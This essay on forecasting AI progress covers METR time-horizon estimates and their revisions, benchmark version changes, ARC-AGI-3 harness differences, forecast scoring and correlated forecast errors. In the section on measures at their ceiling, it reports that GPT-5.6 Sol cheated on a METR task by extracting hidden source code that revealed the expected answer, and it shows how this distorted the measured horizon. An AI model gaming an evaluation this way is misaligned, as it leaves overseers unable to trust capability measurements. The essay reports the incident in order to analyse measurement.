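METR (2026) explained its mistake later that month. Its software should have chosen the horizon h and the steepness β that best fitted each model's successes and failures, but it also applied a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

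The slope β strongly affects the estimated horizon of a strong model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks and few longer tasks exist. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, so the horizon is 4 × e^(0.85/β) hours, which is 9.3 hours with β = 1 and 11.5 hours with β = 0.8. The same result on four-hour tasks gives a horizon nearly a quarter longer with the lower slope, because the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

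Other defensible choices would have changed Opus 4.6's horizon more than the correction did. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the human task times might take another 25–40% off the standard estimate, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. The direction of the next revision seems hard to predict. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower recent 50% horizons, but a reanalysis from November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

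### Linking an old task set to a new one

Replacing a task set, unlike correcting an error, changes what the evaluator measures. In January 2026, METR replaced suite 1.0, which had 170 tasks, with suite 1.1, which has 228 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Its announcement gives the values from both suites for seven models.

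| Model | 50% horizon, suite 1.0 (minutes) | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Anyone with a forecast on the old suite has to translate it. The usual tool is a linking equation:

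log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon) + error.

If b = 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so growth rates stay the same. If b is above 1, the new suite increases the ratios between horizons, so the same models appear to have improved faster.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated b at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old suite would then correspond to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. This fits METR's finding that the doubling time since 2023 was about a fifth shorter on suite 1.1. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its estimate is based on seven models.

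Seven points are too few to estimate the link precisely. Costa calculates that a sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from b = 1 only if it is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 models. His method also treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's interval for GPT-5 on the old suite ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

Costa left out one model at a time to check whether the result depended on any single model, and the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. That check can miss the combined effect of two models that shift the slope in the same direction. A straight-line fit that is not in Costa's paper, using the seven pairs in the table, gives b = 1.26. The March correction may explain the difference from his estimate, since he froze his data in August. Without the two versions of GPT-4, b falls to 1.03, with an interval of 0.60 to 1.47.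 Most of the evidence for stretching therefore comes from two old and closely related models.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, offers a possible reason why the two GPT-4 horizons moved so far. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Both GPT-4 horizons on the old suite are in that range, where a small change in success rates can move a horizon a long way. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

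If a question written for suite 1.0 has a threshold of 8 hours, the equivalent on suite 1.1 is 13.9 hours when the link is based on all seven models, and 10.3 hours when the GPT-4 versions are left out. Both figures extrapolate well past the longest suite 1.0 horizon in the table, which is under five hours. METR re-estimated 14 models in all, so a link based on all of them looks possible, and would be worth having before anyone converts a threshold this way.

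METR soon updated suite 1.1 as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the next round of results that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Thresholds written for suite 1.1 now need their own link to the updated suite.

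### How much of the public record fits together

Costa had set out to forecast capability from training compute, the computation used to train a model. He compiled 62 AI systems and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026, and found that only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon. This count is separate from the seven that link the two suites. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no METR horizon.

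A line fitted through those seven systems would reflect which companies disclose compute as much as it reflects compute itself. Still, the gap is partly due to which systems Costa included. METR's log of updates lists several open-weight models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but those measurements predate suite 1.1, the version he took his horizons from.

He also found that 52 of the 71 events with substantive numbers, or 73%, came from METR's suite 1.1. The other 73 events are mostly model releases. The squares of the sources' shares add up to 0.542, and the inverse of that is 1.85, so the record has about as much variety as one with two equal sources. Costa seems to have counted each system's 50% and 80% horizons as two events, since 52 is exactly twice 26, the number of systems with METR horizons. Counting each system once would bring METR's share down to 58%. Even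 then, one mistake at METR, such as the one it corrected in March, could affect most of the numbers a forecaster might check against each other.

### FrontierMath after its corrections

Epoch AI gave forecasters a month's warning before it revised FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it released the corrected version on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* repeats Epoch AI's summary that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

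Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which cover all but the hardest problems. If a model could earn no credit on those 128, a published score of 40% meant that it had solved 70% of the sound problems. This is the extreme case, since some of the errors may not have affected the marking. A forecaster working on 20 May did not yet have the corrected scores but knew they were coming and could have guessed that they would be higher. The forecast should therefore have been higher for a question that resolved on the latest version than for one tied to version 1.

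### Two scores for one model on one day

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The evaluator, ARC Prize, published both scores on the same day. They come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the state of the game to a model and return its moves, so neither score is a correction of the other.

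ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of losing the earlier parts. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It plans to report results from both.

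Forecasters can easily take the baseline from one test and the outcome from another, as with o3 on FrontierMath. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison. Going from 7.8% to 62.7%, both on the Standard harness, multiplies the odds by 20, while going from 7.8% to 99.9% multiplies them by nearly 12,000.

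There is no fixed conversion between scores on the two harnesses. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, a fourfold increase in the odds. Changing the harness raised Astra's score at maximum reasoning effort from 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC Prize's semi-private games, a 42-fold increase in the odds. The comparison is rough because the games differ, but a forecaster who applied GPT-5.6 Sol's fourfold increase to Astra's 62.7% would have expected about 87%.

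### A measure at its ceiling

Saturation is easy to recognise in a percentage score, which stops at 100%, but harder to recognise in a time horizon, because the fitted curve can cross 50% beyond the longest task in the suite. No task in suite 1.1 takes people more than 30 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate of where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of failed runs. Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours.

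GPT-5.6 Sol made this worse by cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and obtained three values, depending on how it treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
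| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. A question with a threshold of 24 hours would resolve "no" under the standard method and "yes" under the other two. If the question accepted only estimates that METR considers robust, it would have no value to resolve on. METR's other evidence, including the long-term trend and scores that OpenAI shared, suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The value of 270 hours therefore resulted mostly from the scoring decision.

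### Adding measurement error to the forecast

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend usually put a spread on future growth. A question that resolves on a published number needs a wider spread, because the evaluator measures both the baseline and the outcome with error. On a logarithmic scale,

published later = published now + growth + (error later − error now).

If growth is independent of the errors, the variance of the forecast is

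σ²(growth) + σ²(now) + σ²(later) − 2ρ σ(now) σ(later),

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. METR describes its 95% intervals as often a factor of two in each direction. One doubling is then 1.96 standard deviations, which makes each σ about 0.51 doublings.

Suppose a model has a published horizon of 4 hours, and a forecaster expects its successor to double that, with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The question is whether the successor's published horizon will be at least 12 hours.

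| Assumption | Standard deviation (doublings) | Probability of at least 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 0.50 | 12% |
| Same task suite, ρ = 0.8 | 0.60 | 16% |
| New task suite, ρ = 0 | 0.88 | 25% |

The correlation of 0.8 is a guess, but there is good reason to think it is positive. If a suite's human times are all too long, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the growth between models is unaffected. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Growth estimates lose much of this protection when the suite changes.

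Extra spread moves probabilities towards 50%, so it raises the chance of an unlikely milestone and lowers that of a likely one. Forecasters who estimate the spread of growth from the scatter of past published horizons have already included some measurement error, and should add less to avoid counting it twice. They should add more near the ceiling, where the interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings.

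### Questions that become void

Widening a forecast's range cannot account for the possibility that the question never gets a valid answer. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk ratings, which voided one of the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems from FrontierMath, leaving 43, so a question on whether a model would solve 45 could no longer resolve yes under the new version.

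A forecaster can treat this as a third outcome and give probabilities for yes, no and void that add up to 100%. If the organisers drop void questions from the scoring, the right forecast is the probability of yes given that the question survives:

P(yes | not void) = P(yes and not void) / P(not void).

The probability of yes, given that the question isn't voided, can differ from the probability that the milestone is reached. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 60% chance of reaching a score on a test by the deadline. Evaluators often retire a test once models do well on it, so the forecaster estimates a 30% chance that the question will be voided if the model reaches the score and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The probabilities are then 42% for yes, 38% for no and 20% for void. If the question isn't voided, the probability of yes is 42/80, or about 53%. A forecaster who reported 60% would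 be overconfident on the questions that are scored, even with a correct view of AI progress.

One void question out of eleven is too little evidence to estimate a general rate, but it suggests that leaving voiding out of a year-long forecast is a mistake, because doing so treats its probability as zero.

### A model resolution clause

A question writer can prevent many of these disputes by naming the version, the set-up, the source and the cut-off date. For a question on ARC-AGI-3, the clause might read:

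> This question resolves yes if ARC Prize's public leaderboard, at 23:59 UTC on 31 March 2028, shows a score of at least 90% for a model that its developer released by 31 December 2027. The score must come from the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3 and the Standard harness, in the versions that ARC Prize was using on the day this question opened. Any reasoning effort and any cost are allowed. Scores from the Provider Adapter, the public games or a developer's own tests do not count. Corrections count only if ARC Prize publishes them by 31 March 2028. If ARC Prize withdraws the relevant scores by then and does not replace them with scores on the same versions, the question is void. In every other case it resolves no.

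The three months after the deadline leave time for late tests and corrections. A clause on time horizons would also need to cover cheating and values that METR marks as unreliable.

The drawback of strict wording is that scores on the Standard harness may come to reflect little of what people can do with a model. Astra had already reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter when its best Standard score was 62.7%. Question writers who care about both can ask two questions, but the two forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together.

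## News that arrives between the forecast and the deadline

Forecasters can change their answers during the months that a question about a year-end milestone stays open. Much of the news that should change those answers comes when companies release models. Forecasts of benchmark records should move in jumps because the records usually do. A record can look like a smooth curve over several years, but over a few weeks it is usually flat and then jumps, as the FrontierMath record did when OpenAI announced o3.

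### A model of releases

Suppose companies release models that could set a record at an average rate of r a month, and each one has a chance q of crossing the question's threshold. The deadline is m months away, and evaluators publish results d months after a release, so only models released in the next m − d months can count. If releases come at random times, the number that cross the threshold in that window follows a Poisson distribution with mean rq(m − d). The chance of at least one is

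P(yes) = 1 − exp(−r q (m − d)).

With r = 0.6, q = 0.25 and m = 6, the probability is 1 − exp(−0.9), or 59%, if results appear immediately. A one-month publication delay reduces it to 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%.

The formula leaves out models that are already released but untested. Adding one such model, with the same 25% chance, raises the probability from 53% to 65%. The formula also assumes that evaluators test every release, but METR warns that it may skip some. If it skipped a fifth of them, r would fall to 0.48 and the original 53% to 45%. If the schedule is known and three releases are certain to come in time, the probability is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, compared with 53% for an average of three at random times.

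A constant q is also unrealistic, because later models tend to be better. Suppose q rises steadily from 10% to 40% over the six months. The average is still 25%, and the probability without a delay is still 59%. With a one-month delay, the probability is 49%, compared with 53% for a constant q, because the delay excludes the month with the strongest releases.

The most doubtful assumption is that releases succeed or fail independently. Companies use similar methods, and a threshold that one model misses may be harder than it looked for all of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks q is either 5% or 45%, with equal probability. The average is again 25%, but the chance of a crossing within six months is only 48%, the average of 16% and 80%. A failed release also makes the lower value of q more likely, which reduces the next model's chance from 25% to 20%. If releases were independent and q were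 known, a failure would not change the next model's chance.

### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

In the first example, with no delay, a forecaster who sees no crossing should go from 59% to 53% after one month, then to 45%, 36%, 26% and 14%. This looks like a predictable decline, but each month there is also a 14% chance that a model crosses the threshold and the forecast jumps to 100%. The average of the two possibilities after the first month is

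0.139 × 100% + 0.861 × 52.8% = 59.3%,

which is exactly the starting forecast. The same is true of any rational forecast. Someone who says 50% today and expects to say 70% next month should say 70% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that does not require knowing what the right forecast was. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If a forecast goes from p to p′, then

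(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster already knows p, and the expected value of p − p′ is zero, so the right-hand side is zero on average. In the release model, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty over the first month are both 0.027.

No uncertainty is left once a question resolves, so the forecast's expected total movement equals its initial uncertainty. Here is an invented forecast path for a milestone that arrives in July.

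| Date | Forecast | Squared change | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | | 0.240 |
| April | 50% | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| May | 75% | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| June | 55% | 0.040 | 0.248 |
| July | 100% | 0.203 | 0 |

Total movement is 0.315, about 31% more than the initial uncertainty of 0.24. Over many questions, an excess this large would suggest that the forecaster was overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before it. Movement persistently below the initial uncertainty would suggest that they were responding too slowly.

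A single path is weak evidence about whether a forecaster is rational. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. They recommend the averaged version of the test only when total movement across all questions is at least 3, which would take about ten paths like this one. They applied the test to forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than a rational forecaster would show. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market passed the test after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

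When an event is likely, a forecast that moves little does not necessarily mean that traders are updating too slowly. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* included the statement that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours. Traders put it at 90% on 22 February, 89% on 19 April and 96% on 16 June. Movement between these three dates was 0.005, while uncertainty fell by 0.052, ten times as much. But if an event has a 90% chance, most of the expected movement comes from the one case in ten where the forecast falls to zero. In the other nine, movement is normally smaller than the fall in uncertainty. Prices two months apart also miss any movement in between.

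### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she added a few hours in case progress was accelerating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she revised the forecast on 5 March.

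Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take that estimate literally and gave more weight to the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also pointed to agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler, although those tasks were much more precisely specified than METR's. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if it could be measured.

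The following calculation, which is not Cotra's, gives a rough idea of how much of this revision the horizon estimate could support. Her January median implies one doubling about every five months. At that pace the record would have been about 6.7 hours by early March, after an adjustment for METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out two weeks after her forecast. Suppose she would have attached a standard deviation of half a doubling to that figure. The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. An estimate that combines the two, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, gives the new measurement a weight of

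0.5² / (0.5² + 0.93²) = 0.22.

The 12-hour measurement was 0.84 doublings above expectations, so the best estimate of the current horizon rises by 0.19 doublings, to 7.6 hours. The table projects both this estimate and the unadjusted 12 hours over the remaining ten months.

| Horizon in early March | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 hours (January forecast) | 5 months | 27 hours |
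| 7.6 hours (weighted estimate) | 5 months | 31 hours |
| 12 hours (taken literally) | 5 months | 48 hours |
| 12 hours | 4 months | 68 hours |
| 12 hours | 3.3 months | 100 hours |

The weighted estimate is probably too cautious, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 share part of METR's measurement error. But halving the measurement error gives only 37 hours. To reach 100 hours, a forecaster had to accept the 12-hour estimate without discounting it and also expect a much faster pace than in January.

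Cotra also had an argument for a faster pace that didn't depend on the Opus 4.6 estimate. She reasoned that very long projects are usually collections of shorter tasks, so an agent that can handle two weeks of work may be able to handle much longer projects by splitting them up. Horizons measured by the time one person would need could then start growing faster than exponentially. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because splitting up a project well requires understanding the whole. The argument is plausible, but no measurements supported it in March.

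She had a stronger case for abandoning her forecast of 24 hours than for replacing it with 100 hours. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, a doubling every 4.6 months would have reached 24 hours by December.

The martingale property gives another check on the size of the move. A rational forecaster who starts at probability p can reach a higher probability x at most p/x of the time. A lognormal distribution fitted to the upper half of Cotra's January forecast puts about 1% on a horizon above 100 hours. In March she put at least 50% on it, a move that a rational forecaster would make at most about 2% of the time. Either the January distribution was too narrow or the March revision was too large, and the calculation cannot show which. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it depends on the far tail of a distribution for which she gave only three points. She had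 also changed what she was forecasting, from the horizon METR would report to the horizon it would find with suitable tasks.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data that included Opus 4.6. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* went much further than Cotra, forecasting 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026. The other forecasters' agreement is weak support for Cotra's revision, because they were partly looking at the same results.

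Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A horizon estimate whose interval spans a factor of 12 is a weak signal of the exact level. The result on the longest tasks, 14 of 19, looks like a stronger signal, but it comes from the same test runs, so counting both in full would be a mistake.

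METR's next major update came on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a work week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the record was at Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well short of her guess from March. The midpoint between 24 and 100 hours on a logarithmic scale is 49 hours, so her January median was still closer than her March guess with six weeks to go. At the reported pace, the trend would reach about 52 hours by the end of December, but the record would rise only if METR published a result for a stronger model before then.

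The comparison is rough because "about a work week" is imprecise and METR had changed its tasks again. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. That is an important objection to treating the horizon as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't affect who was closer to the number METR reports.

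### Which forecast to score

Cotra now has two forecasts for the same date, and it isn't obvious which should count. Scorers can use a forecaster's last forecast, an average over the whole time the question was open, or the forecast in place at a fixed time before the deadline. These methods can rank the same forecasters differently.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a time average. Each forecast stands until its author replaces it, and counts in proportion to how long it stood. In the platform's Baseline score, higher is better, 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. For a yes-or-no question the score works out as

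100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to what happened)).

Forecasters score 0 points for the time before their first forecast. The table shows three invented forecasters on a question that is open for six months and resolves "yes" on the last day.

| Forecasts | Last forecast | Time average | Three months before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% throughout | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 40% for five months, then 95% | 93 | −11 | −32 |
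| Nothing for five months, then 95% | 93 | 15 | 0 |

The last-forecast method rewards people for reading the news just before the deadline, and it doesn't distinguish someone who was wrong for five months from someone who made no forecast during that time. The time average rewards forecasting early and updating promptly, so it measures diligence as well as judgement. Metaculus tries to separate diligence from judgement with its Peer score, which compares each forecast with others on the same question.

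Scoring forecasts at a fixed lead time is the fairest way to compare people's foresight, provided they all forecast at about the same time, but it does not reward updating. Metaculus considers one-off scoring suitable for limited events where everyone forecasts simultaneously. It also offers "spot" scores, which use only the forecast in effect at a set time, usually when the platform reveals the crowd's forecast.

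Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the platform's combined forecast for 69 resolved questions about AI at a single moment, when each question closed. The time between closing and resolution made no detectable difference to accuracy. That is surprising, since distant events should be harder to predict, but the questions with long waits were not the same as those with short waits, and some may have been easier.

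### Questions that resolve early

A time average needs a special rule for questions that can resolve before their deadline. Suppose a question is open for twelve months, and only one model, due at the end of the first month, has any chance of reaching the milestone. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance. If it succeeds, the question resolves "yes" after one month. If it fails, the forecaster can switch to nearly 0% for the remaining eleven months.

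If the platform averaged only over the time the question was open, the first month's forecast would make up the whole score after a success but a twelfth of it after a failure. The forecaster would maximise

0.5 × ln q + 0.5 × (1/12) × ln(1 − q),

and the best report is q = 12/13, or 92%, even though they believe 50%. Scoring the last forecast before resolution is worse still. The first month's forecast would then count only if the model succeeded, and the best report would be 100%.

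Metaculus avoids this by always averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the time after an early resolution as 0 points. The first month then has the same weight in both cases, and the best report is 50%. But correct forecasts can earn very few points. If a twelve-month question resolves "yes" after one month, someone who said 80% from the start gets about 6 points instead of 68.

### Why early reviews favour fast forecasts

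A similar problem arises when somebody reviews a set of forecasts before all the deadlines have passed. An arrival in 2026 immediately shows that a forecast of "not before 2028" was too slow, but a forecast of "before 2028" that is too fast can't be refuted until 2028.

Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving within two years, and the chance of arrival stays constant over time. After one year, about 29 will have arrived. Only those questions have resolved, all of them "yes", so a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 50% appears far too pessimistic. On the resolved questions, that forecaster has an average log score of 0.69, while someone who said 90% has 0.11 (lower is better). At the two-year deadline, when about 50 milestones have arrived, the averages over all 100 questions are 0.69 for the calibrated forecaster and 1.20 for the other.

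Questions about a value on a fixed date largely avoid this bias, because they do not resolve as soon as a threshold is reached. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications. Most of his questions appear to have asked for values on fixed dates, so early arrivals are unlikely to explain the result.

Date forecasts can be scored fairly before the event happens, as long as the absence of an arrival counts as evidence. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that the milestone arrives by time t, and f(t) the corresponding density. At a review at time c, the log score is

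−ln f(T) if the milestone arrived at time T, before c

−ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not arrived by c.

The second line uses the probability the forecaster gave to no arrival by c. Together the two lines are an ordinary log score for a question whose possible answers are every date up to c and "later than c", so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. Metaculus treats numerical questions similarly. If the outcome falls above or below the question's range, it scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end.

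Suppose one forecaster's median arrival time is one year, another's is four years, and both assume a constant chance of arrival over time.

| What the review finds | Median of one year | Median of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrived after one year | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Not arrived after two years | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Arrived after exactly one year | 1.06 | 1.93 |

Until the milestone is reached, the penalty grows for the forecaster who expected it sooner. The scores for arrivals depend on whether time is measured in years or months, but changing the unit adds the same amount to everyone's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

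This also corrects the ranking for the 100 milestones. If the chance of arrival is constant over time, a forecaster who gives 50% for two years gives 29% for the first year, and one who gives 90% for two years gives 68%. Scoring all 100 milestones after a year on whether they have arrived gives averages of 0.60 and 0.93 respectively, so the calibrated forecaster is already ahead. The reviewer needs a forecast for the intermediate date, and if a forecaster gave only a probability for the deadline, the reviewer has to guess how the probability rises over time. Surveys can avoid this by asking for probabilities at two or three dates instead of one.

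Publication delays also affect this score. If results normally take a month to appear, the lack of a report after twelve months only shows that the milestone had not been reached by about month eleven. Using F at eleven months reduces the faster forecaster's penalty from 0.69 to 0.64.

Reviewers should also choose the review date in advance. Opus 4.6 prompted Cotra to revisit her forecast in March, ten months early. A disappointing model would have been less likely to prompt a review, because a better one could still have appeared in the remaining ten months. If forecasters mostly publish early reviews after surprisingly strong results, those reviews will make past forecasts look too slow even when the scoring rule is sound.

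## Why errors on different milestones go together, and how to forecast them jointly

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 30% chance of arriving by the end of next year. The expected number of arrivals is three, but the ten probabilities alone do not determine the chance that none will arrive, or that nearly all will. If the milestones are independent, the chance of none is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and the chance of seven or more is about 1%.

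Now suppose the year will be either fast or slow for AI progress. A fast year has a 30% chance, and each milestone then has a 72% chance of arriving. In a slow year each has a 12% chance. Every milestone still has a 30% chance overall, because

0.3 × 72% + 0.7 × 12% = 30%.

The chance of none is now 0.3 × 0.28¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.88¹⁰, or 19.5%, and the chance of seven or more is 21%.

| Milestones that arrive | If independent | If the year is fast or slow |
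|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 19.5% |
| 1 or 2 | 35% | 43% |
| 3 or 4 | 47% | 8% |
| 5 or 6 | 14% | 8% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | 21% |

A plan for three or four milestones to arrive fits the most likely result in the first case but an unlikely one in the second. Checking the ten forecasts one at a time can't reveal this difference, because each milestone has the same probability in both cases. Revealing it requires a joint forecast, which gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes.

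### Three kinds of correlation

Outcomes can move together even when forecasts contain no errors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that when Google released Gemini 3, it led on nineteen varied benchmarks at once. A forecaster who expected exactly that would have made no errors.

Forecast errors can also be correlated. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from September 2024 and found that it would have been slightly too low over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier during that year was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who had used that trend to forecast several benchmarks would have tended to be too low on all of them for the same reason.

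Finally, errors can be correlated across forecasters who share evidence. The respondents to the AI Digest survey all saw the same outdated Cybench record, so taking the median of their hundreds of answers to the Cybench question could not remove the error that record caused.

A joint forecast needs the second kind. What matters is how far surprises will coincide, given everything the forecaster already expects.

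### The common-factor model

A simple model of correlated errors has one common factor, general capability C, which affects every milestone, plus some noise that belongs to each milestone alone. In the model behind the ECI, an AI system scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With noise added, milestone i arrives by the deadline if

C + eᵢ ≥ Dᵢ,

where C is the capability of the best model by then, Dᵢ is the difficulty and eᵢ is the noise. The noise covers whatever makes a model better or worse at this benchmark than its general capability suggests. If the noise terms are independent, so are the milestones once C is known. They are correlated only because nobody knows C in advance. The fast and slow years are the simplest version, with two possible values of C.

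If σ(C) is the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about C, and σ(e) is that of the noise, the errors on two milestones have a correlation of

σ(C)² / (σ(C)² + σ(e)²).

The same formula shows why correlations between benchmark scores are a poor guide to correlations between forecast errors. Ho and colleagues list capability estimates for 17 notable models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 0.37 on their scale. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Scores on two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.78 across those models. But a forecaster looking one year ahead already knows most of the trend. If their uncertainty about C also has a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors have a correlation of only 0.5.

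A surprise in C also has a predictable effect on each milestone. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 units a year, so if C comes out 0.2 above expectations, benchmark milestones arrive about four months early. Ho and colleagues also fitted the logarithm of METR's time horizon as a linear function of capability, with a slope of 3.69, so the same surprise multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.2), or about 2.1. A forecaster whose time horizon forecast is one doubling too low should expect their benchmark forecasts to be too low as well.

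### How much of AI progress one factor explains

The best evidence for a single factor is that one number per model predicts most of its scores. The capability estimates of Ho and colleagues explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimates also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which the researchers had not used to make them. Individual benchmarks explained less of the variance in time horizons, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data.

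Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. As the formula shows, benchmarks that cover a long period look more strongly related than they would among models of the same year, because models released years apart rank in almost the same order on any test.

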